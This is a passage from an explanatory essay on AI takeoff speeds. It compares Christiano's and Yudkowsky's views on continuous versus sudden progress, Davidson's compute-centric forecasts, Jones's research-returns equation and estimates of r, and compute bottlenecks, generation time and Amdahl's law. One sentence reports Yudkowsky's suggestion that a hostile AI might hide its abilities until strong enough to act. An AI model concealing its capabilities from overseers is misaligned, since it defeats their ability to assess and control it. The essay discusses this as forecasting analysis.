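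A developer could also jump ahead by suddenly using far more chips to train a model. The middle estimate from Gundlach and colleagues' compute trend is that effective compute has been growing about 12-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase would be worth slightly less than two years of progress. That would be a serious lead, but it is harder to achieve now than when training was cheap, because every leading developer already spends heavily on training.

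Yudkowsky suggests there could be an overhang of knowledge. The first humans had to learn everything slowly, but a newly general AI could write code from the start, absorb enormous datasets and master Go after a day of playing against itself. However, AI systems have already learned much of this knowledge. Language models have trained on a large share of public text, and reinforcement learning has given them a lot of practice at math and programming.

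The remaining argument for a jump is that models have knowledge they can't yet apply well. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3, without further training, once the setup preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. This shows that a trained model can have a lot of unused ability, though ARC-AGI-3 is only one set of puzzle games, and nobody has shown that such a simple change would help as much with research or business tasks.

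### Christiano's case for continuity

Christiano's positive argument, from his 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", is that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and therefore usually comes first. If a slightly worse version of a world-changing AI would change the world nearly as much, the AI with the largest effects will follow one whose effects were nearly as large. Competition strengthens the argument. If somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, somebody else could have profited six months earlier by raising half as much and training one that was merely transformative.

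AI Impacts explains why this should apply especially to economic value. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets went faster than 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend up to a hundred times more to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but what buyers got for their money would not. Nuclear weapons may be an example, since they caused a vast jump in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

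Christiano calls a take-off slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. He expects this to happen, and also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one, but he put the chance of a fast take-off at about one in three.

The test counts a take-off as slow if total output completes a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling begins, so it measures speed as well as smoothness. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI can improve gradually while its share of the economy is too small to affect total output, until it suddenly dominates. Suppose AI's output triples every year and everything else grows at 3% a year. The four-year doubling then finishes about two months before the first one-year doubling begins, so the take-off narrowly counts as slow. If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the four-year doubling finishes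 about four months too late, and the take-off does not count as slow even though growth is just as smooth.

Yudkowsky doubts that the change will appear in economic output at all. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone. Regulators could keep self-driving cars off the roads for years after the technology works, and designing a vaccine faster saves little time when approval takes most of it. An AI with hostile aims might also hide its abilities until it was strong enough to act.

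Yudkowsky's more general answer is that people often find the smooth measure only afterwards. GPT-3 surprised many people when it came out in 2020, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten later showed that the GPT models had roughly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a standard test of text prediction. Another commenter, Gwern, replied that nobody could have told from that trend which score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky agreed, and said you would need to have watched the same thing happen on other planets to predict from smooth trends when the important thresholds will be crossed.

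Christiano offered to make predictions about revenue, jobs, benchmarks or any other measure Yudkowsky preferred, and said he would be sceptical if Yudkowsky couldn't propose any. This seems fair. Yudkowsky is right that we can't predict from a smooth loss curve when a particular ability will appear, but that uncertainty isn't evidence that progress will jump when it does.

### Continuous but very fast

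Even smooth progress could leave little time to react. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerous to ski down. According to the LessWrong post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, writers on AI risk have mostly become less confident of a jump while keeping their other basic assumptions.

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long a take-off would last by dividing a gap in effective compute by the speed of crossing it. The gap is between the effective compute needed to train AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks and the amount needed to train AI that could do all of them. Davidson's best guess is that the second amount is 10,000 times the first, but he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

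A comparison with chimpanzees supports the low end. Human brains have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and by Chinchilla's rule a model three times larger needs three times as much data, which means about ten times the compute. The high end is plausible because AI has large advantages at some tasks, such as those that depend on memory or have plentiful training data, so it might do 20% of human work long before it could do the rest.

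The speed of take-off depends on the product of software efficiency, the compute that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. In Davidson's simplest calculation, where AI does not help with research, effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year and crossing a 10,000-fold gap takes eight years. A more careful model of human investment lengthens this to about 12 years. Letting AI automate part of the work on software, on chips and in the wider economy shortens it to about five. Davidson ran the model many times with inputs drawn from their plausible ranges, and the median time was about three years. Crossing the gap took less than ten months in a tenth of the runs and more than 12 years in another tenth.

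His personal probabilities also allow for jumps and delays that the model omits. Assuming that AI reaches the end point by 2100, he gave about a 25% chance to a take-off of less than one year and about 60% to one of less than five years. Even without a discontinuity, he gave about a 15% chance to a take-off of less than a year.

Recent growth in effective compute has been faster than in Davidson's simplest calculation. The table compares the two rates for three sizes of gap.

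| Extra effective compute needed | At 3.2-fold growth a year | At 12-fold growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2 years | 11 months |
| 10,000× | 8 years | 3.7 years |
| 100,000,000× | 16 years | 7.4 years |

The last column may be too optimistic for large gaps, because spending on training can't keep growing at its recent pace for seven years. The column also leaves out any further acceleration from AI. Uncertainty about the size of the gap matters much more than either of these omissions, since it changes the answer by a factor of eight.

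Davidson's model assumes that capability improves continuously with research effort, so it can't settle whether progress will jump. It also leaves out limits on training data and delays in putting AI to use. Its main contribution is to show that a take-off of a year or two doesn't require a missing insight or a sudden threshold.

### Telling them apart

The three positions lead to different expectations about what people would see before AI surpasses human experts.

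| What to watch | Sudden jump | Smooth, with years of warning | Smooth but very fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| New models against the earlier trend | On trend, then one model years ahead | On or near trend | On a steepening trend |
| AI's help with AI research | Small until AI can do nearly all of it | Grows over many years | Grows within a few years |
| World output | Near-normal growth until the jump | A four-year doubling comes first | A one-year doubling may come first |
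| Leading developers | One may pull far ahead | Several stay close | Several stay close, but a few months' lead matters more |

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known candidate for a jump in general capability. Even on Anthropic's own index, it was only four months ahead of the earlier trend, and the models released since then fit a steepening curve better than a single jump. ARC-AGI-3 scores rose very steeply, but several models scored between the early scores and the latest ones, and the benchmark tests only one kind of task.

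AI became useful to researchers before it could replace them. The recent acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic also fits gradual automation, although better chips and human ideas could explain some of it. If AI's contribution keeps growing at this pace, there may be few years of warning.

World output has not come close to doubling in four years. So far this is little evidence for or against a discontinuous jump, because Christiano would expect such growth later, Yudkowsky would not expect it at all, and Davidson's model allows for either.

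The leading developers have stayed fairly close together, as shown by OpenAI's and Anthropic's scores on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026. This is some evidence against one company having a secret insight that puts it years ahead, although companies also have stronger models they have not released.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky put the probability at 16% or more, and Christiano first put it below 4%. Several models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had the better forecast, but AI's mathematical ability rose in visible stages, so the result is better evidence of fast progress than of a jump.

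None of this rules out a later jump. Astral Codex Ten notes that Yudkowsky also expects steady growth until shortly before the end, so years of smooth trends are only weak evidence against his view. A company's internal results would be much stronger evidence for a jump if a new model were two years ahead of the trend on several broad measures and the versions saved during its training showed no intermediate levels of performance.

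## Returns to research effort when AI does the research

Progress could also keep accelerating without any jump. If AI takes over the research, each improvement in AI speeds up the next one, but the remaining improvements get harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate these opposing effects with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers make AI software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

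Suppose two AIs each write one paper a month, and the number of AIs doubles each time efficiency doubles. If the next doubling of efficiency requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, they take three months and then four and a half, so progress slows down. If they require only three papers and then four and a half, they take one and a half months and then just over one, so progress speeds up. Progress speeds up if the number of papers required less than doubles each time.

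### Jones's equation

Economists describe the same contest with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain growth in a whole economy:

Ȧ = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here the efficiency of AI software, and Ȧ is how much it improves per unit of time. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, doubling the number of researchers would double the speed of progress, but at 0.6 it makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

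The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = δL^λ A^(−β)

If β is 0.4 and the number of researchers stays the same, software that is twice as good improves at only 76% of its earlier rate. Chan and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development also needed substantially more research labour over time to keep up the same rate of progress. Jones attributed steady growth to a growing population, and with it a growing number of researchers.

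When AI does all the research, better software itself supplies the extra researchers. The amount of AI labour is L = CA, where C is the compute available to run AI researchers and A is the work they get out of each unit of it. Putting this into the equation gives:

Ȧ/A = δC^λ A^(λ−β)

If C stays fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. Economists write the ratio λ/β as r. As software improves, the growth rate rises if r is above 1, falls if r is below 1, and stays constant if r equals 1. In the toy example, r is 0.63 when the papers needed triple each time and 1.7 when they grow by half.

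Some papers use r differently. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes the same substitution but uses r for the whole exponent on A in the formula for Ȧ, which is 1 + λ − β. That exponent also passes 1 when λ passes β, but with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, it is 1.2, while the ratio λ/β is 1.5. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the same threshold as a requirement that a 1% improvement in software raise the speed of further improvement by more than 1%.

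### How fast the loop would run

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, that factor is 0.87. If the first doubling takes three months, the second takes 2.6 and the third 2.3. An endless series of these doublings would take about 23 months in total, at which point the software in the model becomes infinitely efficient. If the two values are swapped, r is 0.67 and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last.

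The table shows how long the software takes to reach a given efficiency gain. The first doubling takes three months in every case.

| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 32× | 12 months | 15 months | 20 months |
| About 1,000× | 17 months | 30 months | 5 years |
| About 1,000,000× | 22 months | 5 years | 25 years |

A loop that is slowing down can still be very fast at first. Software improves about tenfold in the first year if r is 0.67, and about 38-fold if r is 1.5. The two would be hard to tell apart early on, since the first two doublings take 6.4 months at the lower r and 5.6 months at the higher.

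Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes software would really become infinitely efficient after 23 months. Ord compares the equation to exponential growth, which often describes the start of a process accurately until some limit slows it. In the example with r at 1.5, doublings take less than a day only once the software is more than eight billion times as efficient as at the start, about a week before the blow-up. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, point out that even infinitely many brilliant researchers couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The equation could still be roughly right for a thousandfold improvement, which would itself be dramatic.

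### What past research implies

Researchers can estimate r before AI does the research, by looking at how human effort has paid off. If software efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation implies that:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research effort

So r is also the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call calculating r from this ratio the naive method. They developed statistical methods that allow for random fluctuations and jumps, such as the one when the chess program Stockfish adopted neural networks in 2020.

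Eth and Davidson give most weight to Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard halved about every nine months. Epoch AI measured research effort by the number of researchers in the field and estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

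A cruder calculation for algorithms of all kinds puts the returns to research effort at about 4. The typical algorithm became 28% more efficient each year when used on large datasets, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. Eth and Davidson advise treating this estimate with particular skepticism.

These figures leave out improvements made after the main training run and most of the benefit of making AI more capable, not just more efficient. Eth and Davidson think each omission could double r, so they estimate r at about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, and AIs doing research on a fixed stock of chips would not. Their best guess therefore allows for both progress that accelerates and progress that fades.

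Ho and Whitfill estimated r for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers in each field in the publication database OpenAlex. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, and its 90% interval, 1.07 to 3.21, starts just above the threshold. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, span the threshold.

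Chan and colleagues also calculate how fast progress would be under these estimates. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months.

But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe because extra researchers usually get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that such values are unrealistic, and hope that the ratio, r, is more reliable than either exponent. If the ratio is right but λ is really 0.6, the tenfold speed-up takes about 37 months instead of 17. To get there, software would have to become about a million times more efficient instead of about 370 times, and it might reach its limits first. Even a perfect estimate of r would therefore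 leave a lot of uncertainty about how soon an explosion would happen.

### Correcting for fixed compute

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using data from OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, and they assumed software efficiency grew about threefold. About two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, so they gave compute a weight of two-thirds and labour one-third. Combined research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year. Efficiency grew slightly more slowly, so r comes out at about 0.96.

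The return r measures the effect of increasing labour and compute together, but only AI labour increases in the loop. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling it raises research input by only 26%, and r has to be divided by three. The estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from counting papers then become 0.4 to 0.6, which is below 1, so the loop fades in all three fields.

The result depends just as much on the threefold rate of software progress. The next table repeats the OpenAI calculation with other rates, including the best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and both ends of its 80% range.

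| Software gain per year | r | r with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3× | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 1.1 |

With the correction, r exceeds 1 only if software has been improving at a rate near the very top of Epoch AI's range. But the division by three assumes that AI labour can replace compute moderately well. If labour replaces compute more easily than that, the correction is too large. If research can't go faster without more experiments, the loop can't sustain itself however high r is.

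Epoch AI gives another reason to think the older estimates are too high. If much of the measured software progress came from training bigger models with a few inventions that work best at scale, research effort accounts for less of it. The newsletter concludes that a software-driven explosion is less likely than its author had thought, but does not rule it out.

### Simulating an explosion

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate how much progress the loop would produce. They start from AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. From then on compute stays fixed. They ran the model many times with four inputs drawn at random from these ranges:

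| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2× | 8× | 32× |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on AI labour (λ, reduced because compute is fixed) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The value of r declines as software improves and reaches zero at the limit. In 57% of runs, the loop produced at least three years of AI progress in one year, and in 18% it produced at least ten. A year of progress here means the amount that software and compute together have recently produced in a year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of that amount, so three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software improvement.

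The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. If software progress stayed at its new speed, with no feedback, fitting three years of progress into one would require a speed-up of at least six times, and fitting in ten years would require at least 20 times. Under Davidson and Houlden's assumptions, the chances of speed-ups that large are 60% and 17%, almost the same as the results of the full simulation. Over a year, the runs in which the loop gains speed roughly offset those in which it loses speed. At the median inputs, each doubling at first takes 97% as long as the one before, and r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit.

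The feedback makes more difference over short periods. Ten years of progress in four months requires software to improve at 60 times the recent rate. No initial speed-up in the model is that large, yet 12% of runs reached that pace.

The evidence for the initial speed-up is thin. In one survey, five researchers estimated that AI progress as a whole would speed up 2 to 20 times, and a simple economic model gave 15 times for software. Davidson and Houlden settled on a median of eight to be cautious. To estimate the distance to the limits, they guessed that training the first such AI would take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime of learning. They multiplied this by between 10,000 and 10 billion to allow for improvements on human learning, such as better data. They say that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

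To get their median for r, they began with the 1.4 for image recognition, doubled it because more efficient training also makes AI more capable, and raised it to about 4 to account for improvements after training. They lowered it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they subtracted 0.5 for the easy ideas that people will have used up by 2030.

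Davidson and Houlden reduce the value from 4 to 3, a far smaller cut than Ho and Whitfill's, who divide by three. If Davidson and Houlden also divided by three and kept their other adjustments in proportion, their final value would be about 0.5 instead of 1.2. Whether the median forecast is a loop that accelerates or one that fades therefore depends on how much research slows when compute stops growing.

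### More researchers or better ones

All these estimates treat a large number of weak researchers as equivalent to a smaller number of good ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

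Tadepalli separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute. Each has its own version of r, and an explosion requires both to be above 1. If only efficiency improves, more and more AIs work on the tasks they can already do while people struggle with the rest. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks.

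Tadepalli estimates capability returns from METR's time horizons and gets 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In simulations that drew every input from its range of uncertainty, an explosion happened 49% of the time, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of cases.

The result depends heavily on how fast software efficiency has been improving. An explosion happened in none of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of those in the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli's model counts only the compute that runs AI researchers. Allowing for a shortage of compute for experiments would lower the probability of an explosion below 49%.

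### How far to trust the estimates

The data behind r are sparse. For language models, Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate had been constant. Erdil and colleagues found that in many fields, no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference (λ = 0). Effort presumably does matter, but a few upward trends contain too little information to show how much.

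Measures of effort are also crude. Counting papers on language processing leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a component of language models that drew heavily on work in image recognition. A new field usually grows faster than the wider research community it draws on, so a narrow count can exaggerate the growth in effort and make the estimate of r too low. If the count doubled every year but the relevant effort doubled every two years, the true r would be twice the estimate. But a count that is too broad includes many people whose work has nothing to do with the progress being measured, and Ho and Whitfill don't know how broad the count should be.

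The estimates for AI also mostly measure research output by how efficiently models train, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently its models run. Chan and colleagues note that nobody knows whether research improves the two at similar rates.

Even an accurate estimate of r would describe only the past. Economists have tested Jones's equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas the AI workforce in these scenarios grows by orders of magnitude within a few years. r must also fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits. Davidson and Houlden allow an enormous range for those limits, which shows how little anyone knows about when the fall in r would start to matter.

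The feedback could also strengthen before it weakens. Cunningham and colleagues allow its strength to vary and estimate it while people still do part of the research. They calculate that a self-sustaining acceleration requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. From the gains that engineers report, they estimate that the increase per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, but they see signs that it has been rising.

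Ho and Whitfill think experiments would now teach us more than further analysis of the same data. To test directly whether a fixed stock of chips holds research back, a company could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements they find. Other experiments could test whether methods discovered in small training runs still help in large ones, or measure how much of software progress comes from better data. If most of it does, an explosion might be less likely, though AI can help produce better data too. The most informative tests would need as much compute as training a leading model, so only a handful of companies could run them.

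## What could slow the loop: compute, training time and hard tasks

Even if r is above 1, AI research will keep accelerating only while nothing else holds it back. AI researchers need chips for experiments, time to train each new model, and people for any task that AI can't yet do. A very large number of AI researchers may also struggle to divide up the work.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers usually can't tell whether an idea will improve a model until they try it, and trying it takes chips. If a company gets 100 times more researchers and no more chips, many of the new researchers may just wait for results. Economists describe this kind of shortage with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

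Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its starting level. The weight α sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is below 0, a fixed amount of compute caps the pace of progress, however much labour the company adds.

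Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, ρ is −0.2, and labour grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. Then L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.398, and the average of the two terms is 0.699. Raising that to the power −5 gives 6, so progress is only six times as fast. With unlimited labour, L^ρ falls to zero and the average falls to 0.5, which makes progress 32 times as fast.

The table shows the pace of progress for other values of ρ, again with equal weights and fixed compute.

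| Research labour | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 2.4× | 2.8× | 3.0× | 3.2× |
| 100× | 3.9× | 6.0× | 7.7× | 10× |
| 100,000× | 5.5× | 20× | 66× | 316× |
| Unlimited | 5.7× | 32× | 1,024× | No ceiling |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a software-driven explosion. It cited an estimate from American manufacturing of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. It concluded that an explosion would stop before software became even ten times as efficient.

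The size of the eventual gain also depends on β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate. Progress that starts at the ceiling of 5.7 times the old pace therefore returns to the old pace once software is 5.7 times as efficient, which fits Epoch AI's conclusion. If β is 0.4, software can become about 76 times as efficient before progress slows to the old pace. With a ceiling of 32 times the old pace, the gain is 32-fold if β is 1 and about 5,800-fold if β is 0.4.

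### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson responds to Epoch AI in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He reports that economists' estimates of ρ in other industries range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. But these estimates mostly come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by only a factor of two. An intelligence explosion would change that ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over changes that large.

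Estimates over longer periods also tend to put ρ closer to zero. The economist Charles Jones suggests this is because companies eventually find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. That may be optimistic, since finding better ways to do research could require experiments.

Factory data also show the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times. If ρ were −0.4, even unlimited labour could not speed up progress that much. These guesses are weak evidence, but they suggest that the manufacturing figure is too pessimistic for AI.

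Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. With abundant labour, a company could design each experiment more carefully, run it on a smaller model, stop it as soon as it looked unpromising and make all its code more efficient. It would also need only one good route to better AI, so it could favour methods that use few chips. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. This estimate rests on his judgement of the ceiling, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower one.

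In that range, the shortage of compute would take effect gradually. Depending on the position in the range, progress is 6 to 10 times as fast with 100 times the labour, and 20 to 316 times as fast with 100,000 times the labour. Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in less than a year.

### Must experiments grow with the models?

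Davidson also replies that companies need experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. The number of experiments would then grow along with the number of AI researchers.

This fails if experiments are useful only when they are close in size to the largest training runs. If each experiment takes 1% of a company's chips, the company can run only 100 at once, however efficient its software is. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen, yet software progress did not slow. But Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the measured progress came from inventions that save more compute in larger models, so growth in training compute could have hidden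 a slowdown in new ideas.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to staff in those years. If chips can easily replace staff, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The first version of their equation is:

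ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the average wage, p is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The estimate of σ is 2.58, so when wages rose 10% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 28% more compute per employee. In this version, compute and labour are good substitutes.

The second version replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Although chips got cheaper, models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

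Using λ and β as in Jones's equation, with r = λ/β, the elasticity determines what a software-driven explosion requires when the number of chips is fixed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Requirement for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r times labour's weight in research above 1 |
| Below 1 | β below 0, so that ideas get easier to find |

Ho and Whitfill used the middle row when they divided r by three. Whitfill and Wu consider the bottom row's requirement implausible, because if ideas got easier to find, even a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion. But an elasticity below 1 doesn't rule out a large temporary speed-up, since the ceiling of 32 in the earlier example corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83.

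Better software doesn't help in the second version, because it makes experiments and full training runs more efficient by the same factor, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Whether Davidson is right depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability or need experiments that grow with the frontier.

The data are too limited to show which of the two versions is correct. Whitfill and Wu had fewer than 30 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore treats the number of near-frontier experiments as constant, while Davidson thinks it fell sharply. The first version uses better data, but adding training compute to the equation changed σ completely, which should not have happened if the first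 version were correct.

Extrapolations from small training runs have had mixed results. DeepMind's worked well for training Chinchilla, but those by Kaplan and colleagues led developers to choose poor model sizes. Chan and colleagues suggest that more research could improve these extrapolations. If so, AI labour might gradually reduce the amount of compute it needs.

### Generation time

Jones's equation, as Eth and Davidson use it, assumes that every improvement in software immediately helps to produce the next. When r is above 1, this leads to infinite efficiency on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without one. An example is:

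Ȧ = A log A

The solution is A₀^(e^t), where A₀ is the starting value. If A starts at 10, it reaches 100, then 10,000, then 100 million after equal intervals. The exponent doubles each time, but A is finite at every point in time. This could happen if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another.

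An equation leads to a singularity if the times A needs for each small increase add up to a finite total as A goes to infinity. The total is infinite for Ȧ = A log A but finite for Ȧ = A(log A)^1.01, so among equations of this kind, only a narrow range gives faster than exponential growth without a singularity.

The range becomes much wider once the model includes generation time, the time one full turn of the loop takes. If each round of AI research takes three months, only eight rounds fit into two years, and eight finite improvements add up to a finite total.

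Ord proves that a singularity can occur only if the sum of the generation times, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, is finite and capability keeps growing without limit from round to round. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which AI doubles the speed of computers and therefore halves the time until the next doubling. If the rounds take two years, one year, six months and so on, infinitely many fit into four years.

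Generation times can also shrink towards zero too slowly for a singularity. Suppose the second round takes half as long as the first, the third a third as long and the fourth a quarter as long. If the first takes two years, a thousand rounds take 15 years and a million take 29, and there is no date by which infinitely many have finished. Enormous improvements in each round would not change this. But if the sum of the generation times is finite, the same small improvement in every round is enough for a singularity.

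The next table shows how much this matters. It uses the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, in which the first doubling takes three months and software becomes infinitely efficient after 23 months. In the last two columns, research continues throughout each round, but the AIs doing it improve only when the round ends.

| Time | AIs improve continuously | Every three months | Every 12 months |
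|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5× | 3.4× | 2.8× |
| 12 months | 38× | 15× | 5.9× |
| 18 months | 1,800× | 110× | 24× |
| 24 months | Past the singularity | 1,900× | 57× |
| 30 months | Past the singularity | 170,000× | 390× |

If each round takes three months, there is no singularity, but the process is still hardly safe, because software is about 1,900 times as efficient after two years. Year-long rounds slow the process much more. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress every year.

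Ord thinks growth would probably accelerate while AI shortens the rounds, become exponential at a much higher rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and level off as software nears its limits. These kinds of growth would be hard to tell apart from early data. If capability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, growth would be faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would never lead to a singularity. Ord therefore suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times.

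### Retraining and its alternatives

If every improved AI has to be trained from scratch, each turn of the loop takes at least as long as a large training run, about three months, however quickly AI researchers find new ideas.

Efficiency gains can shorten training runs. If a new method halves the compute needed, a company can reach the same capability in 45 days instead of 90, or train for the full 90 days and get a better model. It can also do some of both. Suppose each generation doubles training efficiency and the company uses part of that gain to shorten the next run by a factor of 1.41. The runs then take 90, 64, 45 days and so on, and even an endless series would take only about 307 days in total. Real runs can't keep getting shorter forever, because their steps have to happen in order and each takes some minimum time.

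A company can also avoid retraining from scratch by improving the model it already has. It can continue training the same parameters, or improve the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. An AI might rewrite that software in seconds, whereas developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. Ord expects that an AI that keeps redesigning its own tools will quickly run out of useful changes if the underlying model stays the same.

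Chan and colleagues say nobody has direct evidence on how far either approach can go. The large gains from reinforcement learning show that models can improve a lot after pre-training, but not how many times in a row a company could improve one model before needing a new one.

### Tasks that stay human

Suppose a research project takes ten days, eight for programming and running experiments and two for deciding what to try. If AI does the first part 100 times as fast and a person still does the second, the project takes 2.08 days, which is 4.8 times as fast. If AI does its part instantly, the project still takes two days, and the speed-up is five. This limit follows from Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to work that people share with AI, where the limit comes from the part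 new enough to need human judgement.

The limit rises as AI takes over more of the work. If people have to do only one day's work in ten, the maximum speed-up is ten, and if they have to do only 1% of the work, it is 100. Tadepalli gives a more general formula for the most research that a company could do with unlimited AI labour, relative to what its staff could do alone:

ceiling = h^(−1/(1 − σ))

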